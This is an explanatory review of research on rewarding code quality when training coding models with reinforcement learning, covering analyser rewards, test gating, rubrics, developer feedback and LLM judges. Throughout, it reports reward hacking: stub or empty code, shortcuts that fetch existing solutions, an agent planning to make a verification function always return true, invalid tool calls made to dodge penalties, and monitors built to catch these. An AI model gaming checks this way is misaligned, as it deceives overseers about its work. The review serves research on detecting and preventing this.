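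In November, about ten weeks after Ronacher's post, OpenAI advertised cleaner code in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the heading "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style". Newsroom America's summary lists cleaner code alongside better results with fewer output tokens. The timing fits Choi's prediction that customers' complaints will push developers toward better code, although OpenAI may have planned the change earlier. If GPT-6.2 does write cleaner code with fewer tokens, then reducing token use needn't make code harder to read, perhaps because most of the reduction can come from shorter reasoning or fewer steps.

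Early reviews don't settle whether the code has improved. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models, but conceded that the user experience could still be better.

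## Adding code-quality measures to the reward

A developer can add a measure of code quality to the reward. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) did this with a set of static analysers. The analysers' scores rose for all three of the small models they trained. They tested one of these models in a blind comparison, and people usually preferred its code. Other experiments show that a model can earn such a reward without writing better code.

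### A library of analysers as a reward

Maxime Robeyns and Laurence Aitchison wrote a Python library that looks for many of the common software weaknesses on an industry list. It combines existing tools with their own checks. For maintainability, it reports overly complex functions, unused code, missing docstrings and poor names. It also reports slow operations inside loops, security risks such as passwords written into the code, and reliability faults such as errors that the program catches and ignores.

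Each finding has a severity, and the library turns the findings into a score between 0 and 1:

```
W = 0.5·N_info + 1·N_low + 2.5·N_medium + 5·N_high + 10·N_critical

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward  = 0.2·format + 0.3·tests + 0.5·quality
```

Here N_low is the number of low-severity findings, and so on. The format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and the tests term is the share of unit tests that pass. A single low-severity finding halves the quality score, while an eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01, so removing the last few findings raises the score most. The formula counts findings per program, not per line, which favours short programs.

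Standard benchmark problems were too simple to separate good code from bad, so Robeyns and Aitchison had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 new ones. Each comes with poor starting code for the model to improve. One problem is to add up the priorities of a list of tasks, and its starting code needlessly hashes every category name and opens a log file that it never closes.

They trained each model twice with GRPO, once with the quality term and once without it, and tested both versions on problems held out from training:

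| Model | Quality, without → with the term | Tests passed, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Code quality rose for every model, but OLMo, the smallest, passed fewer tests. Its reward still went up because the reward gives quality more weight than tests. OLMo gained 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037 from quality and lost 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026 from tests.

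To check whether the analysers' scores matched human judgement, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert annotators pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without labels, and asked which was of higher quality. The annotators chose the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). In one published pair, the quality-trained model's function has none of the faults in the other model's, which imports a module it never uses, declares no types and guards against an error that can't occur.

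This is good evidence that the reward improved how the code looks to an expert. It is weaker evidence that the code is easier to maintain, because the annotators did not have to change it. The quality-trained Qwen model also passed more tests, so the annotators may have preferred some of its code because it worked. Some simple faults also remained after training. Another published function from the same model imports a module it never uses, and has a declared return type of integer although one branch returns the word "Overflow".

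### Experiments with larger models

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) tested a similar reward a month before Robeyns and Aitchison, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It measured maintainability more narrowly, using MyPy, a tool that finds missing or inconsistent type declarations in Python. The quality reward was 1 if MyPy reported nothing and 0 otherwise. Code that didn't run received a full reward of −1. For all other code, the full reward was the average of the quality reward and the share of tests passed.

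They also trained models on each half of the reward alone, which shows what each half does. These are the results for their smallest and largest models on 519 programming problems:

| Reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: no MyPy issues | 0.5B: both | 7B: passes tests | 7B: no MyPy issues | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
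| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Average of the two | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

When trained with the combined reward, the 7B model passed as many tests as when trained on tests alone, and the share of its solutions without issues in MyPy, a type checker, rose from 15% to 92%. However, Yao and colleagues measured this improvement with the same tool that supplied the reward, and type declarations are a small part of what makes code maintainable.

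The row for tests alone shows that this reward barely changed the share of solutions without MyPy issues, as the covariance rule predicts if type declarations have almost no connection with passing. But on tasks that involve database queries, training on tests alone cut the share of the 7B model's programs with no detected vulnerabilities from 88% to 6%. In the smaller models, the share fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. The usual vulnerability in these tasks comes from pasting a user's input straight into the query, and a program that does this can still pass every functional test. Yao and colleagues designed their detector to flag too much rather than too little, so some of the flagged programs may be safe, but that can't explain a fall of this size within one model. Training on tests can therefore remove a quality that the tests don't check, even when most of the model's programs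 had it before training.

Later work has mostly asked whether analysers help models to write correct code. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one of five rewards at a time. A reward from static checks, with no tests, changed the pass rate on HumanEval by between −3.0 and +3.7 percentage points. It also cut training time by up to half for some models, because nothing had to run the generated code. Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checks as an alternative to tests, but some of the differences behind this recommendation are very small. For example, one model trained with static checks solved only one more HumanEval problem than its test-trained version. They did not measure whether the code became easier to maintain.

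Another line of work varies the reward across the tokens of an attempt. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trace each warning from the analyser Ruff to the tokens that caused it and penalise only those tokens. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46% to 65% on a set of basic Python problems. But the reward also included test results, and they did not train a version without the Ruff term or report any measure of code quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether targeted penalties produce cleaner code.

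### Empty code has no warnings

Most analysers look for faults, and a program that does nothing has few. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for quality alone, and it learned to write empty code or only comments. Similarly, 99.8% of the programs written by the 0.5B model in the table had no MyPy issues, but only 4.4% passed the tests. Kadam cites a second study in which rewards from an analyser alone pushed models toward short or empty code. The review also describes effectively empty output that scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a traditional formula that combines length, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume.

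The larger models trained on MyPy alone did not collapse this way. The 7B model passed 56.5% of the tests, 2.5 points lower than before training. This is probably because a capable model can satisfy MyPy by adding type declarations to a real solution, so training doesn't reward an empty program more than a real one. The risk of collapse is greatest when real solutions keep triggering warnings that the model can't easily remove. With a stricter or noisier analyser, this would happen even to a capable model.

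Adding a test term to the reward reduces the incentive to write stubs (functions that return a fixed value and do no work) but may not remove it. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, a stub with no findings would earn 0.70, with 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality. A correct solution with one medium-severity finding has a quality score of 1/3.5, or 0.29, and earns 0.64 in total. If the models scored as the versions trained without the quality term did, with perfect formatting, the average attempt would earn 0.75 for Qwen and 0.69 for OLMo. A stub would therefore have earned slightly more than an average honest attempt for OLMo, the only model whose correctness fell. Robeyns and Aitchison don't report that OLMo wrote stubs, and the fall could have another cause.

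Gaming can also be much less obvious than an empty file. Kadam describes a user study of a system that revises code until the security analyser CodeQL reports no problems. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed. A model can also satisfy MyPy by declaring a value's type as `Any`, which turns off most checks on that value and leaves maintainers without information about its type.

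### Counting quality only if the tests pass

The usual protection is to count the quality score only if the code passes its tests. Posterior-GRPO, one method that Masud and colleagues describe, adds a preference score for the model's reasoning only after the code has run successfully, so good-looking reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

The table uses invented numbers for four ways of responding to a hard task to show how a gate changes the best strategy. The quality score comes from an analyser. The "averaged" reward is half the pass rate plus half the quality score, and the "gated" reward is the pass rate multiplied by the quality score.

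| Strategy | Pass rate | Quality score | Tests only | Averaged | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub that does nothing | 0% | 1.0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Quick, messy solution | 25% | 0.3 | **0.25** | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Careful solution | 20% | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Careful solution minus its input checks | 20% | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.45 | **0.14** |

Tests alone favour the messy solution, and the average favours the stub. The gate removes the stub's reward, but the careful solution still doesn't score highest. Removing its input checks leaves fewer branches, which raises the analyser's score, and no test includes an invalid input. Losing these checks is a serious loss, because input validation and error handling was the only property of the starting code that CodeThread could link to later failures.

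A developer using the gate also has to decide how much correctness a model should give up for quality. If a passing solution always earns at least 0.5 and the quality score determines the other half, the messy solution earns 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.163 and the careful one 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160, so the messy one is slightly ahead again. The minimum the developer chooses determines which of the two the model learns to write.

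With GRPO, a gate does something that smaller weights can't. Suppose that all eight attempts at a task fail every test, and that one is a stub with a quality score of 1 while the other seven are real attempts with scores of 0.6. Under an averaged reward, only the quality scores then separate the attempts:

```
mean quality = 0.65        standard deviation = 0.132

stub:           (1.0 − 0.65) / 0.132 = +2.65
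real attempts:  (0.6 − 0.65) / 0.132 = −0.38
```

As with the length penalty, a smaller weight would leave these advantages unchanged, so the model would learn only from the analyser on tasks that are too hard for it. A gate would set all eight rewards to zero on these tasks, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

That protection also means that the hardest tasks contribute nothing to training. All-or-nothing test rewards have the same problem, and *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses partial credit to reduce it. It also gives a lower reward to passing code that has serious security findings. Partial credit keeps more groups useful but rewards some code that doesn't work. A developer could give partial credit for tests and still withhold all credit for quality until every test passes.

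Even a strict gate depends on the quality of its tests. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect models that write code to pass the specific tests instead of solving the task, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. The review also mentions an agent that planned, during a frontier RL run, to make a verification function always return true. Code like this can pass the gate and then receive the full quality reward, because a function that only returns true is short and simple.

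### Most studies measure only what they tried to improve

A reward that reduces warnings could make code slower, less secure or harder to follow, and few researchers would notice. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted, including 15 of the 124 that trained a model's weights. Researchers checked correctness more often, but for 161 of the 561 reported improvements in a targeted quality, they didn't report the effect on correctness.

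Many studies also compare a method that makes several model calls with a baseline that makes one. Kadam therefore gave every method the same number of calls, usually four, though calls can differ in length. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the best. To choose it, Kadam discarded answers that failed the example tests in the task description, then picked the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from a set of analysers.

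Two of the methods used analysers more directly. In the feedback loop, the model receives up to three warnings and revises its code, and the revision is kept only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. The other method is RL with GRPO and a gated reward, which requires the code to pass the tests and have no analyser findings. Kadam trained only the two Gemma 4 models this way. In the table, the RL-trained models also generate four answers and keep the best. The table's readability and maintainability ratings, from 1 to 5, come from a language-model judge that corrects for length.

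| Model | Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% |
| | Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% |
| | Feedback loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% |
| | RL, best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | One attempt | 28.9 | 3.96 | 89.2% |
| | Best of four | 20.7 | 4.27 | 86.4% |
| | Feedback loop | 10.8 | 3.84 | 84.1% |
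| | RL, best of four | 14.0 | 4.44 | 92.9% |

The feedback loop removed the most warnings, but the judge rated its code less readable than best-of-four's on all four models in the main comparison, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. A judge from a different company also rated it lower on three of the four. Both methods used four calls, the loop to satisfy an analyser and best-of-four to make separate attempts. The first judge still rated the loop's code above a single attempt's on three of the four models.

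The gate kept the RL-trained models from collapsing into trivial code, and these models left about a third fewer issues than best-of-four sampling from the untrained models. The gain nearly vanished on measures that the analysers don't compute. Cognitive complexity did not change detectably, the judge's rating rose by 0.03 points on one model and 0.17 on the other, and human raters saw a difference of 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Most of the improvement from the reward was therefore in the scores given by the analysers it included.

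Kadam did not train a model on tests alone, so we can't tell how much of this result came from the quality term rather than from RL in general. The effect on correctness is also unclear. The 31B model lost 7.7 points on HumanEval+ compared with its single attempt, while the 26B model gained 3.7. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither trained model differed detectably from a single attempt.

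### Training and prompting are different tests

Kadam's best-known result comes from a wider comparison of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Each technique was compared with best-of-n sampling on the main measure of the quality that technique targets. One did better by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than the margin, and the other 43 were within it. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two wins larger than the margin of error.

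Only ten of the 66 techniques train the model, so this result doesn't settle how well rewards work. The rest change the prompt, the information it contains, or what happens while or after the model writes its answer. CodeChain, the only one to win the comparison, has a model revise its own code. Best-of-n is the right comparison for these methods because both use extra calls on every task. Training is done once, and nearly all the trained models then answer in a single call. Seven of the ten training techniques improved every measure of their target over one attempt by the untrained model. Three did so over the best of two attempts, although that gives the untrained model twice as many calls.

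Training can also change habits that prompting barely affects. When Yao and colleagues asked their untrained 7B model for maintainable code, the share of programs without MyPy issues rose from 16% to 23%. Training on examples of maintainable solutions raised it to 87%, but the model passed fewer tests than before. Training with the combined reward raised it to 92% and improved the test results. A prompt's failure to improve a quality is therefore weak evidence that a reward for it would fail too.

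Best-of-n can still help a developer test a proposed reward before training. The developer can rank a model's answers by the reward and ask people whether the top-scoring ones are better. If they aren't, training on that reward probably won't help either, since it also makes high-scoring answers more common. Drawing more answers makes the test more demanding. On both Gemma models, Kadam found that the answers chosen by best-of-n passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests as the number of draws grew, even though warnings kept falling. RL can push a model much further toward high scores than sixteen draws can, so a decline that already appears in sampling is a serious concern.

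### Reward models that learn what readable code looks like

A model trained on examples of better and worse code might score `register_task` as a better name than `_task_accelerator[6]`, which an analyser can't do. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one is better than the other, many of them from changes that developers had merged on GitHub. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability.

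They used the pairs to train reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model gives a program a single score, and a developer can state in words which of the five criteria the score should reflect. Unlike a test suite, the models can score a fragment that doesn't run. They also don't need a new rubric for every task.

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages to measure how often a reward model gives the better program the higher score. Existing reward models showed limited ability to judge anything except correctness, so using one to reward readability would have added mostly noise, which GRPO's division can magnify.

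When a reward averages several criteria, one can interfere with another, and the pairs also helped with this problem. Paul and colleagues found that a single model could score several criteria with little interference when the prompt described them, and that learning about the other criteria need not make the model worse at judging correctness.

Their research questions cover how well the models score and rank code, including code designed to mislead them, but not what another model learns from training on those scores. A model in training can start to write code unlike anything a developer has merged, and the scores may be less reliable for such code. Kadam reports signs of this problem with older readability models trained on human-written code. Their scores for AI-generated Java had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings.

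## Rewards from rubrics and from developers' reactions

A static analyser applies the same rules to every project, so it can't check whether a change does what one particular task asked for or what that project's maintainers would want. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, studied four rewards that come closer to this, each on a different kind of task:

| Task | Source of the reward |
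|---|---|
| Repairing an existing project | Tests, plus agents that screen the tasks and watch for cheating |
| Building a web page | A rubric, applied by a model that sees the page in use |
| Everyday work with a developer | The developer's replies |
| Writing a whole program from a specification | An agent that inspects and tests the program |

The team wants a reward to be cheap enough for training, to cover most of what the user wants, and to stay accurate while a model is trained to maximise it. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little. Language-model judges cover more, but models learn to exploit them during training. Expert reviewers do well on coverage and accuracy but cost too much.

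### Tests that don't match the task

The Qwen team builds its repair tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests, and some are flawed. The full instruction for one task is "do-while loop", but its tests also require an operator the instruction never mentions. Another task refers the agent to a private Slack channel for the details. A third has a test that requires a message to contain the original programmer's typo, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails. If some attempts at such a task pass by luck, training reinforces whatever those attempts contained.

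The team finds these tasks with an agent that can read the project, run commands and inspect the tests. The agent judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. The second judgment is harder, and the agent's best version made it with a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% compared with human labels. Tasks that a model never solved were also more often faulty, so an unsolved task may be faulty rather than merely difficult.

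The Qwen team then used RL to train an internal model with and without this filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) filter training tasks with a reviewing agent. It compares four attempted solutions with the written requirements and rejects the task if its tests pass a wrong solution or fail a right one. An agent trained on 3,000 filtered tasks beat one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks on all three benchmarks compared. But the filter also removes tasks that leak the answer or are too easy or too hard, so removing tasks with mismatched tests accounts for only part of the difference.

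Both filters make a test-based reward more accurate about behaviour, but the two leap-year functions from earlier would still earn the same reward.

### Passing tests the wrong way

Even a well-matched test can reward cheating. In 4.3% of its training attempts, a Qwen model fetched a ready-made solution, such as the original pull request. Of these attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training would reinforce this behavior.

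The team added a monitor that reads each attempt's commands, network requests and edits, and lowers the reward for suspicious steps. At intervals, a reviewing agent looks through new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet recognise. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
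| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model solves far more tasks honestly, but its total pass rate is nearly eight points lower, so a developer who looked only at the tests would choose the other model. The figures in the first row are probably somewhat too high for both models, because any shortcut the monitor misses counts as honest work.

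### Why the Qwen team expects every fixed reward to fail

The team points out that people often can't say everything they want until they see a solution that lacks it, so any reward written in advance leaves something out. Training then searches for outputs that score well, including those that do so only because of the omission. A stronger model finds more of these, so a reward that worked for a weak model can reinforce the wrong behavior in a strong one. A reward can also stop being informative when the evaluator can't tell good programs from very good ones, because it gives them all the same score and every advantage is zero.

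From this the Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. The monitor's list of shortcuts needed regular updates, which is consistent with that conclusion. But experiments on one company's models can't rule out that a fixed reward could stay effective for a long time on a narrow task. The team also says its rewards don't solve the problem that a repair of the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass every test.

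### Rubrics written for one codebase

A rubric based on the project's own code can sometimes tell a repair from a workaround. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a rubric before any grading took place. The model could read the code and existing tests but not the hidden tests or the official fix. It wrote about 20 criteria per task, in four groups:

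- whether the edits are small and in the right place
- whether the change meets the request
- whether it leaves tests and unrelated code alone
- whether it should work when it runs

Without running any code, GPT-5 then gives each patch (a proposed change) a weighted rubric score of the kind described earlier.

In one task, matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, crashed when a user placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the picture with tight margins. A model's patch avoided the crash by reporting the small chart's size as zero. The patch passed all the official tests, but the layout now ignored the small chart, so that chart could end up in the wrong place. The patch failed the rubric's criterion that the chart keep its position and size.

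Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose one patch out of 16 for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the official tests:

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
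| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing with the rubrics gave 56–63% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. When the same model wrote the rubrics from the task description alone, without exploring the project, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points.

For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, mostly because they identified a missed cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were redundant, mistaken or too specific. A rubric for the web framework Django, for example, required the agent to keep its changes between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file. Even the official human fixes scored only 0.82 on average. As a reward, such a rubric would push a model toward the particular fix the rubric's writer had in mind.

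There is less evidence on maintainability. The rubrics penalise unrelated edits and fixes in the wrong part of the code, both of which matter to maintainers. But the rating scheme treats purely stylistic criteria as low in value, and the official tests are still the main measure of success.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle to training with rubrics. A rubric costs about $0.25 to write and $0.003 to apply to each patch, so covering the 1,700 tasks and 13,800 attempts in the Surge AI training run described earlier would cost roughly $460. The score is available as soon as the attempt ends. However, Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches and left RL to future work, so they don't show how well the rubrics work when a model trains against them.

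For RL, a judge also has to be right about individual attempts, because GRPO depends on comparing them. On web pages, the Qwen team's rubric judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when it compared two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time, although ties may explain part of the disagreement.

Whole programs are harder still to grade. The Qwen team's evaluator writes its own checklist from the specification and then tests the program. Early versions often read the code without running it, and sometimes fixed a bug before grading the program. Clearer instructions helped at first, but adding more rules eventually made the grading worse. The best evaluator, based on Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four programs 70% of the time. A model trained only on programs that an evaluator rated highly scored 23.5, compared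 with 21.6 for training on the same number of randomly chosen programs. Training on all the programs, about twice as many, gave a score of 24.8.

### What developers say next

Users rarely rate an agent's work, but their next message often shows what they thought of it. The Qwen team collected about 125,000 sessions between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

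The complaints were mostly about code that didn't work (57%) or a misunderstood request (21%). Only 2% were about communication, such as an analysis that the engineer couldn't follow, and there was no category for code that is hard to maintain. The 2% is probably too low, because the labelling model recorded only one reason per complaint and gave communication the lowest priority.

The team then trained a model on this work, raising the probability of what developers had approved of, lowering the probability of what they had complained about, and imitating the rest as usual. The model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated everything. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. A judge also rated its communication 26.5% higher on tasks it failed, so it seems to have learned something about explaining problems from the developers'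 replies, even though few of them complained about this directly.

A simpler method only changed how much the model imitated each part. When this method ignored the disliked work altogether, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, so a model can apparently still learn much from work that annoyed a user.

### The OpenHands critic

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at what happened to the code as well as what users said. They used 38,241 conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to train a critic, a model that reads a record of the agent's work and predicts whether it will succeed.

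They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments. A segment starts with a user's request and includes every command, edit and tool output until the agent declares the work finished. Wang and colleagues then traced the agent's commits to pull requests, which gave them two possible labels:

- **Merge:** whether the maintainers accepted the pull request. Every segment that contributed to it gets the same label.
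- **Code survival:** the share of the lines written in a segment that are still there in the merged version.

If an agent writes 200 lines and someone removes 50 before the merge, survival is 0.75. For the best critic, only complete survival counted as success, so this segment would be a failure.

Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% a survival label, because most work never reaches a traceable pull request. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 mark each segment for 24 features, such as skipped tests, a misunderstood request, or a user asking to undo the work. The critic learned to predict these features for every segment, and the merge or survival outcome for segments where it was known.

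When comparing a segment whose code survived completely with one whose code did not, the best critic ranked the two correctly 69% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. A critic trained only on benchmark attempts, with test results as labels, was correct 45% of the time. Training on test results therefore did not help it predict which code developers keep, though some of the failure may be because benchmark attempts look different from real conversations.

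The critic was more useful for choosing among attempts. On the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts passed and others failed, its choice passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. This difference equals about 4.7 percentage points over all 500 tasks. Without the 24 features, its choice passed 63.6% of the time.

Its value for training is less clear. Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate three equally large sets of segments:

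| Training examples | SWE-bench tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 233 |
| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments the critic rated highly | 239 |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 252 |

The critic's gain of six tasks could easily be chance. Actual survival did better but is available for only a small share of the work. Wang and colleagues suggest using the critic as an RL reward but did not test this.

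In their data, segments in which the agent added unrequested features were four percentage points more likely to succeed in real use, and segments in which it took risky actions without permission were five points more likely. Skipping tests made no detectable difference. If these associations also hold among attempts at the same task, the covariance rule implies that a reward based on such outcomes would make unrequested features and risky actions slightly more common.

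### What coding-tool companies report

Companies with many users can collect reactions much faster. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the code editor Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

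```
0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions from its Copilot assistant. GitHub began to also count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early RL version then wrote long suggestions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

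Pull requests can also mislead because they show finished changes without the steps in between. GitHub trained a model on its internal pull requests to predict a developer's next edit, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing.

Cursor later applied its method to its coding agent, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could train a new version of the model on users' reactions every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

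Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

For the next model, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, but not how Cursor calculates them. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor sometimes added new rewards in response to such habits, but the report doesn't explain what caused this one. The length penalty may have contributed, because it weights thinking separately from tool calls, and moving reasoning into a comment could have reduced the penalty.

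For this model, Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, to avoid the magnification of tiny differences described earlier.

### Unread code and late costs

A company that already has users can collect developers' reactions at little expense, but those users have to work with each new version of the model while it is still being trained. A larger problem is that developers may accept changes without reading them.

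Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers who read a change accept 90% of clear code and 70% of cryptic code, while those who don't read it accept 90% of both. Clarity then raises acceptance by 20 percentage points if every developer reads the code, but by only 2 points if one in ten does. That 2-point gain is smaller than the four-point advantage of unrequested features in the OpenHands data. A reward based on code survival has the same weakness, because a line that nobody reads is unlikely to be removed.

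Wang and colleagues also define survival only up to the merge, and Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. A confusing design may cause trouble only months later, when someone has to extend it. Waiting that long would conflict with how these systems are trained. Jackson and colleagues want reactions to the current version of the model, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising. With a new version every five hours, a reaction that arrived after six months would be to a model about 870 versions behind the current one.

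A company could still use late outcomes to check a faster reward. For similar tasks, it could compare how much work high-scoring and low-scoring changes needed six months later. If the high-scoring changes needed more, the company would know that its reward was favouring code that is hard to maintain.

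## Training a model against a language-model judge

When a language-model judge supplies the reward, training amplifies whatever the judge rates highly, including things the developer never meant to reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) describes an experiment measuring how far a judge's scores drift from the quality they are meant to measure.

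People could not grade every stage of training, so gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, took their place as the "gold-standard" judge. The experiment had three stages:

1. The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller judges, made from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce those scores.
3. A writing model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on a small judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps. Along the way, both the small judge and the gold-standard judge graded its answers to 1,000 other requests.

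Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges started by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with RL, using a reward of 1 − (error)²/81. A judge that missed the right score by 3 points earned 0.89.

### How the two scores moved

When the judge scored immediately, the training score climbed until most of the writing models had the maximum of 9. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. With a larger judge, it peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold-standard score fell every time.

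With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training score again approached the maximum, but this time the gold-standard score also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

A developer could not have predicted this from how well each judge agreed with the gold standard beforehand. In the table, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect:

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Writing model's gold-standard score late in training |
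|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately, with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, trained by RL alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, trained by RL alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the gold standard first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the gold standard first | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the best agreement had a rubric for each request, but the model trained against that judge still ended with a low score, even though this kind of help improved the choice between code patches in the previous section. In both successful cases, the judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's full reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens before each score. A version that had learned from much shorter reasoning, about 43 tokens, did worse in training.

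Agreement predicted so little because Liu and colleagues measured it on answers that existing models had written, while training pushes a model toward answers unlike any of those. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that a developer who tries to remove a bias from a reward can't use any score computed on a fixed set of answers to tell whether the change removed the bias, overcorrected, or moved the bias to another trait. The developer has to examine what a model writes after training on the repaired reward.

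Agreement figures can also overstate how reliable a judge is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement with people on a common benchmark corresponds to about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people rated equally good.

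### What earned 89.6%

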